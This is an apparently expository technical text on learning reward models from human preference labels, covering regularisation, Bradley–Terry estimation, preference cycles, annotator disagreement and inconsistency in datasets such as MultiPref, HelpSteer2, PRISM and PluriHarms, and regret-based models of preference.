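Christiano and colleagues also tested a condition without the weight penalty, which they called "no regularization" although it kept the dropout. The labels came from a program with access to the true score, with 700 per robotics task and about 5,500 per Atari game. These labels never contradicted each other, so the experiment could test whether the penalty helps a model learn from few labels, but not what it does when annotators disagree.

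### A different penalty with the same name

Papers on language models often use "regularisation" to mean a penalty on the policy. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has a chapter called "Regularization" about ways to stop a language model from changing too much during training. Without them, a model optimised too hard for the predicted reward can end up repeating itself, switching languages or producing nonsense.

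In the standard version, which Zhu and colleagues also use, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_0$ and makes it follow the learned reward less strongly. It can't change which labels that reward fits, because the reward model has already finished training.

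The distinction is less clear in DPO, whose implicit reward comes from comparing the trained model with the starting model. Anything that keeps the two models close also keeps the rewards small. From here on, "regularisation" means a limit on the reward.

### How steep does the reward have to be?

For near-duplicate clips, we can work out exactly how much freedom a reward function needs. Measure the distance between two clips by the distance between their features, and say that a reward function has slope at most $K$ if

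$$|R(\sigma) - R(\sigma')| \le K \times \text{distance}(\sigma, \sigma')$$

for any two clips. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, and *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) defines it in the same way for rewards that depend on an embedding.

In the Hopper example, let A and A′ be a distance $e$ apart, and B and B′ as well. We want the reward function to fit both labels with a margin of at least $m$:

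$$R(A) - R(B) \ge m$$
$$R(B') - R(A') \ge m$$

Adding these and regrouping gives

$$[R(A) - R(A')] + [R(B') - R(B)] \ge 2m$$

Each bracket compares two near-duplicates, so it can be at most $Ke$. Therefore $2Ke \ge 2m$, and

$$K \ge \frac{m}{e}$$

Suppose we want the reward model to be 90% confident in both labels. The odds are then 9 to 1, so the margin must be $\log 9$, or about 2.2. If the near-duplicates are 0.1 apart, the slope must be at least 22. If A and B are 1 apart, a slope of 2.2 is enough to fit the first label on its own, so adding the contradictory label makes the minimum slope ten times as steep.

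As $e$ approaches zero the required slope grows without limit, and at zero we're back to two opposite labels on the same pair.

This calculation depends on the margin. With a slope of at most 5, the reward function can still rank both winners above both losers, but only by 0.5, which corresponds to 62% confidence. A slope limit alone can never make a satisfiable set of labels unsatisfiable. If some reward function fits all the labels, dividing its rewards by 1,000 also divides its slope by 1,000 and leaves every ranking unchanged. But the margins shrink by the same factor, so the model's predictions end up close to 50%. "Conflict" under a slope limit therefore means that no reward function within the limit can fit all the labels with the confidence we asked for.

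When a clip's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards and the limit applies to each step's reward, the distance between two clips is the sum of the distances between their matching steps. Small differences therefore add up. Two 25-step clips that differ by 0.004 at every step are 0.1 apart.

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) argues that real reward models have a limited slope. Their inputs and outputs lie within a bounded range, and weight decay, clipping and similar methods keep their parameters bounded. Under these conditions, neural networks made of standard parts have a finite maximum slope. That maximum can still be large. If it is 1,000, the reward model can easily fit both Hopper labels, and the limit only matters for clips that are much closer together.

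### How large do the weights have to be?

A slope limit handles pairs of near-duplicates, but larger groups of labels can also nearly cancel. For linear rewards, an exact condition covers every case. As before, the reward is $R(\sigma) = w \cdot \Phi(\sigma)$, and $z_i$ is the winner's features minus the loser's in label $i$. We now limit the length of the weight vector to $\|w\| \le B$.

The convex hull of the vectors $z_i$ is the set of all their weighted averages. For two vectors it is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. The condition is:

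> Some $w$ with $\|w\| \le B$ gives every label a margin of at least $m$ if and only if the convex hull is at least $m/B$ from the origin.

To see why the distance is necessary, suppose $w$ gives every label a margin of at least $m$. Then $w \cdot v \ge m$ for every weighted average $v$ too. But $w \cdot v$ is at most $B\|v\|$, so $\|v\|$ must be at least $m/B$.

To see why this condition is sufficient, let $v$ be the point of the hull closest to the origin, at distance $\rho$. By the argument behind Gordan's theorem, $v \cdot z_i \ge \rho^2$ for every label. If we scale $v$ to length $B$ and use it as the weight vector, every margin is at least $B\rho$, which is at least $m$ when $\rho \ge m/B$.

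Ramdas and Peña (2014), in *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins*, prove the underlying result that the best margin for weights of length 1 equals this distance whenever the labels can all be satisfied together. They also extend Gordan's theorem to show that either some weight vector of length 1 gives every label a margin above $\gamma$, or some weighted average of the $z_i$ has length at most $\gamma$. So if the difference vectors for a group of labels nearly cancel, a regularised reward function can't fit all those labels well.

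We can apply this to Hopper with two features, distance travelled and body height. In one label, the winner travels 1 unit further and is 0.1 higher. In the other, the winner travels 1 unit less and is 0.1 higher:

$$z_1 = (1,\; 0.1), \qquad z_2 = (-1,\; 0.1)$$

The line between them is closest to the origin at $(0, 0.1)$, a distance of 0.1, so a margin of $\log 9$ again requires $B$ to be at least 22. The smallest weights that work are 0 for distance and 22 for height, so the reward function cannot reward movement to the right, which the 2017 instructions put first. It would also predict, with almost 99% confidence, that people prefer a robot 0.2 higher to one that travels ten units further. With $B = 5$, the best possible margin is 0.5, as it was for a slope of 5.

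Adding a label can bring the hull closer to the origin but never move it further away. The labels can therefore become harder to satisfy within a fixed limit on the weights as the dataset grows, even if no label outright contradicts another. The hull's distance from the origin also shows how near the labels are to an exact contradiction. Subtracting 0.1 from the height difference in both labels gives $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, which cancel, so no weights of any size can satisfy both.

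If the hull surrounds the origin on all sides, Ramdas and Peña measure the strength of the contradiction by the radius of the largest ball around the origin that fits inside the hull, counting only directions in which the labels vary. For a cycle of three items with one feature each, the radius is about 0.71. Any weights of length 1 that sum to zero must then rank some loser above its winner by at least that much. But a slight change to the features can make the radius drop suddenly to zero. *Margins, Kernels and Non-linear Smoothed Perceptrons* (2015) gives a similar result for a broad class of non-linear functions.

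### Without any limit, the rewards never settle

Regularisation creates conflicts, but it is needed for more than generalisation. Without it, if a reward function fits every label, the Bradley–Terry loss has no minimum at any finite rewards, because scaling up the rewards always lowers the loss. For example, a margin of 1 on every label gives a loss of about 0.31 per label. Doubling all the rewards lowers it to 0.13, and multiplying the original rewards by five lowers it to 0.007. The 10% error assumption doesn't fix this, because the loss still falls towards a limit (about 0.05 per label) without reaching it.

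For the rewards to be finite, every way of dividing the items into two groups must leave each group with at least one win over the other. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, trace this condition to a 1957 paper by Ford. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, give an equivalent version, in which a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other item.

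A preference cycle is a chain of wins from A to B followed by a chain of wins from B back to A. If each item has its own reward, the Bradley–Terry model gives finite rewards only when every item shares a cycle with every other item. No reward function can satisfy every label in a cycle, so when the model gives finite rewards, no reward function can satisfy all the labels.

Many datasets fall in between. Butler and Whelan show how to tell what happens to any two items:

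| Chains of wins between A and B | Estimated difference in reward |
|---|---|
| In both directions | Finite |
| From A to B only | Infinite, in A's favour |
| In neither direction | Undetermined |

In the dataset where no clip appears twice, the lookup table's reward for each winner ends up infinitely far above the reward for its loser, while the difference between clips from separate pairs is undetermined. The table therefore assigns probability 1 to every choice people have already made but provides no basis for predicting any other comparison.

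Butler and Whelan point out, however, that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of logistic regression, which uses features and can keep the rewards finite even if no item appears twice. In the earlier example where length was the only feature, no weight on length fits both labels. Increasing the weight without limit would keep raising the loss on one of them, so the best weight is finite.

When rewards have no limit, a single unlucky label can lead a policy to choose a worse option. Zhu and colleagues consider three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first two options 1,000 times, but compare the first and third only once. The third option has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, its estimated reward is infinitely higher than the first option's, and a policy trained on these estimates chooses it instead of the first.

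Zhu and colleagues' solution is to move each label gradually towards the model's own prediction during training. In effect, the model ignores comparisons with too little data behind them. Label smoothing, a simpler approach, replaces certainty with a fixed probability. If training treats each chosen response as preferred with probability 90%, the loss for that label is lowest when the model also predicts 90%, which gives a margin of $\log 9$, the same as in the slope and weight calculations. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) compares ordinary and softer labels on the data with the strongest preferences. With ordinary labels, the training loss soon fell to zero and the model learned surface patterns. With softer labels, the loss couldn't reach zero and the model learned more robust features.

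*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), where annotators give graded preferences, found that the rewards of both chosen and rejected responses went to extreme values without regularisation and stayed bounded with it. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL penalty to the reward model itself and proves that the loss then has a single finite minimum.

The most direct solution is to require every reward to lie between $-B$ and $B$. Bong and Rinaldo note that a best estimate then always exists, but object that choosing $B$ requires knowing in advance how far apart the true rewards are. If $B$ is too low, the model can't express strong preferences that everyone shares. If it is too high, a single unopposed label can still push rewards to the limit.

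### Richer features can expose cycles

A narrow representation is the only kind of regularisation that can make labels strictly unsatisfiable, because items with the same features must have the same reward. Dong and colleagues study how the fit changes as the representation gets richer. In their model, each annotator has a personal score for every response and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Averaging over annotators gives the pooled preference $\bar p$ for each pair.

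A representation $\phi$ can't tell some pairs apart. Let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all the pairs that look the same as a given pair. Dong and colleagues compare the loss of a reward model, $\mathcal L(r)$, with the loss $\mathcal L^*$ of a predictor that knows every pooled preference, and show that the difference splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathcal L(r) - \mathcal L^* = \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, \hat p)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

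$\hat p$ is the reward model's prediction, and $D$ is the KL divergence, which here is the extra loss from predicting one probability when another is correct. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the representation can express but a single reward can't. DPO's loss splits the same way.

They illustrate this with the two-thirds cycle. Two yes-or-no features describe its three responses as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With only the first feature, the first and third responses look the same. With both, all three are distinct, and the cycle is visible. If we draw the two responses in each comparison independently and use the best reward function each time, the average losses are:

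| Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| First only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The second feature moves the loss from one column to the other without changing the total, because the best reward function gives all three responses the same reward in every case.

Dong and colleagues' main theorem puts a lower bound on the total, which they call the excess loss. For a representation with $d$ dimensions and any $\delta$ between 0 and ½,

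$$\text{excess loss} \ge 2e_d + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2 Q, \qquad \text{where } c = \log(\tfrac{1}{2}+\delta) - \log(\tfrac{1}{2}-\delta)$$

The term $e_d$ is the average squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p$, and $Q$ is a weighted probability that three randomly drawn responses form a Condorcet cycle in which every majority is at least $50\% + 100\delta\%$, as seen through the representation. The weight is at most ¼ and is smaller when one majority is very lopsided. For the two-thirds cycle with both features, the bound is 0.012, about a third of the true excess loss of 0.038.

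The theorem applies to reward functions whose predictions for each pair are no more extreme than $\tilde p$. Dong and colleagues call this a mild condition, but it can exclude the ordinary best fit. In the earlier ranking, 60% of people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards predict that 63% prefer A to C, which is outside the permitted range.

To show that the two terms move in opposite directions, Dong and colleagues also assume that richer representations only add distinctions and never remove any, so $e_d$ can't increase with $d$. They prove only that a lower bound on the cycle term never decreases, not that the term itself always increases. The lower bound subtracts $3e_d/\delta^2$. For $\delta = 0.05$, this makes the bound uninformative unless $\tilde p$ is typically within about 1.4 percentage points of $\bar p$, even if every three responses formed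 a cycle.

Dong and colleagues conclude that both the smallest and the largest representations can be worse than one in between. This doesn't follow from cycles alone. A reward model can ignore extra features and keep the same reward function, so if each representation contains the previous one and the model fits known pooled preferences as well as possible, adding features can't raise its total loss. The loss can rise if the condition on predictions rules out the earlier reward function, if training stops short of the best fit, or if the model has too few labels and overfits.

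Their experiments began with synthetic data from several types of annotator, whose scores combined a shared ranking, a cyclic component that varied between types, and random noise. They then used three real datasets: ratings of jokes from Jester, rankings of types of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot responses from MT-Bench. They used pretrained text encoders to produce the features for the real data. In every case, as the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, though for MT-Bench they claim only that it may be.

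The theory predicts the rise in agreement cost, but the rise isn't evidence that people's preferences about jokes or sushi contain cycles, since the 60% ranking has an agreement cost and no cycle. Random error also raises it, particularly for pairs with few judgements, because a pair with a single judgement has a measured preference of 0% or 100%. In the synthetic data, each representation did contain the previous one, and extra features can't worsen the best possible fit, so the upturn in the total more likely reflects incomplete fitting than cycles.

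Training the features and the reward together doesn't guarantee a good compromise either. Dong and colleagues analyse a process that repeatedly fits a reward model and then shifts the responses towards those with high rewards. This process need not reduce the embedding error or the frequency of cycles, and it can settle only when every response in the data has the same reward. The total excess loss increased over ten rounds on synthetic data.

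### Merging clips can create a contradiction or hide one

Dong and colleagues find that coarse features hide cycles, but in the Hopper example it was treating similar clips alike that caused the conflict. Both are possible, as three labels about six different clips show:

1. A over B
2. B′ over C
3. C′ over A′

Each clip with a prime is a near-duplicate of the clip with the same letter.

| What the features distinguish | What the labels look like | Most labels any reward function can fit |
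|---|---|---|
| All six clips | Three unrelated pairs | 3 |
| A, B and C, but not their near-duplicates | A cycle | 2 |
| Nothing | Comparisons between identical clips | 0 |

Merging the near-duplicates connects the three labels and creates a cycle. Merging everything removes the cycle, but only because the reward function can no longer rank any clip above another. Dong and colleagues start with a pooled preference for every pair, so a cycle is already present and coarser features can only hide it. In a dataset where each clip appears once, the cycle appears only after some clips are merged.

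The least harmful amount of merging depends on how different the near-duplicates really are. Dong and colleagues show that if people's scores for responses have slope at most $L$, merging responses within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other changes the pooled preferences by at most $L\varepsilon/2$. With a slope of 1 and a distance of 0.1, that is at most 5 percentage points. At the same distance, the slope of 22 from the Hopper example gives a limit of 110 points, which is no guarantee because preferences can't change by more than 100.

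A slope that steep may reflect a real difference between the clips. For example, the robot in A′ may be about to fall over, and anyone who noticed would prefer B′. Richer features would then remove the conflict by letting the reward model learn that difference. But if the clips are equivalent and the two annotators care about different things, richer features would let the model memorise which annotator saw which clip. The training loss is equally low in both cases, so we can only distinguish them using labels on new clips.

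## How do conflicting preferences arise in practice?

Most preference datasets can't show how often annotators disagree, because they contain only one label per pair or only the majority's answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual annotators' answers for two datasets of language model responses. The datasets' creators had previously released only combined answers.

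### How often do annotators disagree?

The first dataset, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators from a pool of 189 judged each pair, and could call either response slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. The second, HelpSteer2, has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators from a pool of roughly 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States scored each response separately for overall helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of 1 between the two scores as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one.

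One study counted a pair of responses as diverging if the annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this count, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, one annotator significantly preferred the first response and another significantly preferred the second.

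Some agreement happens by luck, so researchers also report how far agreement exceeds chance. Zhang and colleagues use a version of Cohen's kappa that works on the squared distance between two annotators' answers:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared distance observed}}{\text{average squared distance expected by chance}}$$

The weighted kappa used here is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for answers paired at random, and it weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two answers. On MultiPref's scale, "slightly better" and "significantly better" for the same response are one step apart, while significant preferences for opposite responses are four steps apart and count 16 times as much. MultiPref's kappa is 0.268 and HelpSteer2's is 0.389, so the average squared distance between annotators' answers was only 27% smaller than chance in MultiPref and 39% smaller in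 HelpSteer2.

Early work on language models reported simple percentages instead. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that the annotators OpenAI selected for GPT-3 agreed with each other 76% of the time, while Anthropic's agreed 63% of the time. If annotators must choose one of two responses, guessing produces 50% agreement, so these figures are 52% and 26% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. OpenAI also picked its annotators partly for agreeing, so its figure is a poor guide to how often people in general agree.

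An agreement rate of 76% is hard to compare with MultiPref's 39% of diverging pairs. If 86% of people preferred the more popular response in every pair, two random annotators would agree 76% of the time, but four would be unanimous on only 55% of pairs, with at least one dissenter on the other 45%. Agreement of 63% would likewise correspond to a split of about three to one on every pair. With one label per pair, about a quarter of the labels would then go against the majority, and the dataset would not show which ones.

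### What do they disagree about?

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to work out a list of causes. Three of them then classified 50 more from each. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to about 160%:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Is a gold or a silver necklace a better gift? (356 words or 53) | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two regional styles of hot pot, compared in a list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
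| Unclear task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | An explanation of Schrödinger's cat for a beginner | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | An algorithm question with a wrong answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| One kind of refusal or another | A loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
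| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | A garbled sum that one response declines to solve | 4% | 4% |

Length is the most common cause of conflict in both datasets. Earlier research had found that annotators favour longer responses on the whole, but individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Richer features can't resolve this kind of conflict. Both annotators and the reward model can already detect that one response is seven times as long as the other, but the annotators disagree about whether the extra length is a merit or a fault.

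Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes, contrary to the usual assumption that a dissenting label is noise. The low share of errors in the table supports this, but the categories come from the researchers' own reading of the pairs, and they could easily find a plausible reason for a disagreement even when an annotator had made a mistake. The three classifiers also agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. Safety and refusal style each account for a sizeable share of the disagreement in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2.

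The causes of disagreement also differ in whether they can be removed. People disagree about the MultiPref question on disciplining a pet because their values differ. One response says that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other begins to list acceptable methods. Clearer instructions could tell annotators which response to choose, but the labels would then record the developer's view instead of the annotators'.

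Other disagreements come from the wording of the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These annotators might agree about which response is more informative and which is kinder, yet still give opposite labels. The prompt about the PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program, is ambiguous in a similar way. Both responses are good, but one treats the prompt as a request to describe such a server and the other as a request to act like one.

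Instructions can affect how closely crowdworkers' preferences match those of experts. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which presents a platform for collecting human feedback, reports an experiment with about 100 crowdworkers who had no background in robotics. Experts first labelled 300 clips of a simulated car turning left across traffic. Crowdworkers who saw only a description of the task matched the experts least often. Adding five worked examples with explanations improved accuracy, and adding a filter raised agreement with the experts to 98%. But the filter discards labels from people who do badly on questions the experts have already answered, so part of the 98% comes from removing disagreement rather than resolving it.

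Annotators' preferences also depend on what they know. HelpSteer2 includes a prompt for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and a response that recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes. The sieve finds prime numbers, not generators, but an annotator who doesn't know that may well choose the response for its confident explanation.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares how a group of highly educated, specially trained annotators and a group hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs, on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. The groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference in quality and the other saw none. The mismatch may not all come from expertise, since two equally trained groups would also differ on some pairs.

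Developers can also create conflicts by merging datasets. In one part of Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response. In another, they chose the response that did not go along with a harmful request. A detailed answer counts as good in the first part and often as bad in the second. Even if the two parts have no pairs in common, their labels conflict when a developer trains one reward model on both and that model has to treat similar responses alike.

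### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) groups these causes under the term "hidden context", which means anything that influences a preference label but isn't an input to the reward model. It includes who the annotator was, which instructions they had, what they knew and what mood they were in. A label records only that A beat B, when A may have beaten B for a person on a low income, or for a person told to consider only safety.

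In their model, a person's score for an item $a$ depends on the hidden context $z$ as well as on the item, so we write it $u(a, z)$. Leaving ties aside, the dataset then shows

$$P(a \succ b) = \text{the share of contexts } z \text{ in which } u(a,z) > u(b,z)$$

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" uses as its main example an invented company whose chatbot advises students on applying to American colleges. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. If 80% of the customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, while the other 20% need the grant, the pooled preference is 80% against the information, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most customers gain slightly, but the students who need the grant may never find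 out how to afford college.

The same 80% could also arise if all the customers were alike and each had a mild preference for other content, choosing it four times out of five. The Bradley–Terry model would describe these customers exactly, with a reward difference of $\log 4$, or about 1.4. With one anonymous label per pair, the two situations produce identical data. If the customers are alike, leaving out the grant suits everyone reasonably well.

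Siththaranjan and colleagues list four sources of hidden context. Annotators may have different preferences, developers may combine labels given for different objectives, and a person may know something that the AI system does not, such as the day of the week. People also make errors, which the model represents as a random value of the hidden context $z$ that changes from one judgement to the next. Including errors makes the idea very broad, because any set of labels can then count as the product of hidden context.

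The idea is most useful when the context is something a developer could record. If the reward model received the customer's income as an input, it could give high rewards both to other content for a high-income customer and to the Pell Grant for a low-income customer, and the labels would no longer conflict. Without that input, the model has to combine the contexts, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does so by a voting rule called the Borda count.

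### Do people agree about clips?

In the 2017 Atari experiments, human labels often worked only about as well as a 40% smaller set of labels generated from the true score. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be due to human error, inconsistency between contractors labelling the same run, or the contractors' uneven pace, which may have concentrated the labels on a few kinds of situation. They thought a better system for outsourcing the work might solve the last two problems. The experiments don't separate the three explanations, so the role of inconsistency is only a conjecture. Disagreement was less likely in their best-known result, Hopper's backflips, because the researchers supplied the labels themselves and had presumably settled what a good backflip looks like.

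*AlignDiff* (2023) measured agreement directly by having three people compare 100 pairs of clips of Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, on each of five qualities. They could also rate the two clips as equal.

| Quality | Agreement, all answers | Agreement, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 84% | 99% |
| Stride length | 81% | 93% |
| Preference for left or right leg | 79% | 97% |
| Height of the torso | 77% | 91% |
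| Resemblance to a human | 72% | 86% |

Most of the disagreement was over whether a difference was large enough to matter. When both annotators saw a difference in speed, they almost always agreed on its direction. Resemblance to a human, the least definite of the five qualities, had the lowest agreement by either measure.

These figures probably overstate how much people would agree in ordinary RLHF, because each question covered a single, usually measurable quality. An annotator choosing the better clip must also decide how much speed matters compared with posture, and two people who agree on every quality can still weigh them differently.

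This problem does not arise in most robotics studies because, like some of the 2017 experiments, they replace the annotators with a program that labels clips using one true reward. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) use such a program on 12 tasks. It draws each label from the Bradley–Terry formula, so roughly 5% to 15% of the labels favour the worse clip. These labels can contradict each other, but the contradictions are random and matter less as the number of labels grows. Collecting more labels does not remove the conflicts between people with different goals.

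Zhou and Biyik also tried labels from human crowdworkers. None of the five methods they compared predicted these labels well, and choosing informative pairs to label worked no better than choosing pairs at random. They think this is probably because the crowd held several different preferences, which their method does not try to represent. But the experiment doesn't rule out that individual annotators were consistent and judged the clips by something other than summed reward.

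Crowd labels can still be good enough to train an agent. *Uni-RLHF* trained agents on filtered crowd labels and on simulated ones, with similar results in most environments. On nine locomotion tasks, using a standard learning algorithm and a simple reward model, the agents scored an average of 73.3 with crowd labels and 73.7 with simulated ones, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Annotators have little to disagree about when the goal is to walk forward quickly and experts have supplied examples.

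### When one person gives different answers

Recording who gave each label would not remove every conflict, because people also contradict themselves. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same survey question months apart, their two answers on several political issues were only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no opinion on the matter and answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people with no settled preference often construct one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. People choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing.

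Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two AI research datasets. In PRISM, people score language model responses, and in PluriHarms, they rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a prompt is. The researchers used a text encoder to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
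|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same prompt, response and language model. One person saw the greeting "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored the answer 10, 50 and 100. Another gave an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache 89 points and later 15. The researchers sorted the 44 cases by hand:

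- In 25 cases (57%) they judged that the annotator had no real preference, as with the greeting.
- In 14 (32%) they thought the annotator had constructed a preference on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- In 4 (9%) the annotator seemed confused or careless. One response merely repeated the prompt and still got 47 points, and then 1.
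- In a single case the annotator appeared to have a real but unsettled view, about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

Wording had large effects on harm ratings in PluriHarms. One annotator gave a rating of 100 to a prompt about how to push a nuclear reactor beyond its safety limits, and 0 to another prompt with the same request in different technical language.

These inconsistencies still affected the combined ratings. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Excluding the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. Age, politics and other personal traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by selecting annotators based on those traits.

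Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections, including that the annotators just weren't paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and do well on clear items, and that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and the type of content. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of them, but it could still explain individual cases, because someone who has no opinion about a greeting would produce the same three scores as someone who isn't reading carefully.

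A second objection is that better statistical models could handle the problem, for example by estimating a separate error rate for each annotator. The reply is that random errors and missing opinions need different treatment, and that ordinary noise models assume errors in both directions, whereas here the less consistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings. This tendency may come partly from the scale, however, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. High ratings and consistency would then go together even if neither caused the other.

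Such effects may be rare or harmless in real training. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common they are outside their study, or whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

The headline percentages also need careful interpretation. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt is more harmful than the other, so a careful person should rate them differently. For the three pairs with the same meaning, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. In PRISM, the 44 exact repeats were all chosen because their scores differed, so they illustrate inconsistency but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs when an item is repeated. The PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The reported average gap across all 683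 pairs is 23.7 points. If only a fifth of the pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by at least 58 on average, but the exact repeats among them differed by 35.

A more basic limitation is that both datasets contain ratings, while reward models usually learn from choices between two items. A person who becomes more generous and adds 30 points to everything will look inconsistent in a dataset of ratings, but their choices won't change. Other inconsistencies do affect choices. If that annotator consistently rated another response 60, the greeting would lose to it when rated 10 or 50 and beat it when rated 100, so a dataset of choices would contain opposite labels from one person about the same pair.

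### A consistent method can produce a cycle

People can also contradict themselves without ever changing their minds. The psychologist Amos Tversky demonstrated this in 1969, in a paper called "Intransitivity of Preferences". His subjects chose between gambles such as these, and saw the chance of winning as a shaded part of a wheel:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | 7 in 24 |
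| B | $4.75 | 8 in 24 |
| C | $4.50 | 9 in 24 |
| D | $4.25 | 10 in 24 |
| E | $4.00 | 11 in 24 |

Gambles next to each other in the table have shaded areas that look almost the same, so a person may ignore the difference and take the larger prize. That gives A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. But A and E have obviously different chances of winning, and the same person may prefer E. These five choices form a preference cycle, and they all follow the rule of choosing the larger prize unless the chances are clearly different. Tversky selected his subjects for showing signs of this pattern, and later researchers have disputed how many of them were truly intransitive, so the experiment shows that such cycles can happen but not that they are common.

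The 2017 instructions for Hopper, with height as a tie-breaker for movement to the right, have the same structure. Suppose an annotator counts anything less than one unit of distance as a tie:

| Clip | Distance | Height |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| B | 10.6 | 1.2 |
| C | 11.2 | 1.1 |

A and B are tied on distance, so the annotator prefers A, which is higher. B and C are also tied on distance, so the annotator prefers B, which is higher than C. But C has travelled 1.2 units further than A, which is enough to count, so the annotator prefers C to A. A single annotator has produced a cycle by following the instructions exactly. An instruction to add up distance and height with fixed weights would have avoided this, but people would find it much harder to apply to a two-second clip.

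### Consistent people, misread

A final kind of conflict comes from the assumption that people compare the total reward of each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, a car escapes an almost certain crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because its car hasn't hit anything yet, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second.

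They propose that people go by regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible play. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that perfect play would still collect from situation $s$. If chance plays no part in the environment, the regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

The first term is the reward the agent could have collected from the start of the clip. The bracket is the reward it did collect plus what it can still collect afterwards. Regret is zero for perfect play and positive otherwise. The proposed model keeps the logistic formula but replaces differences in reward with differences in regret.

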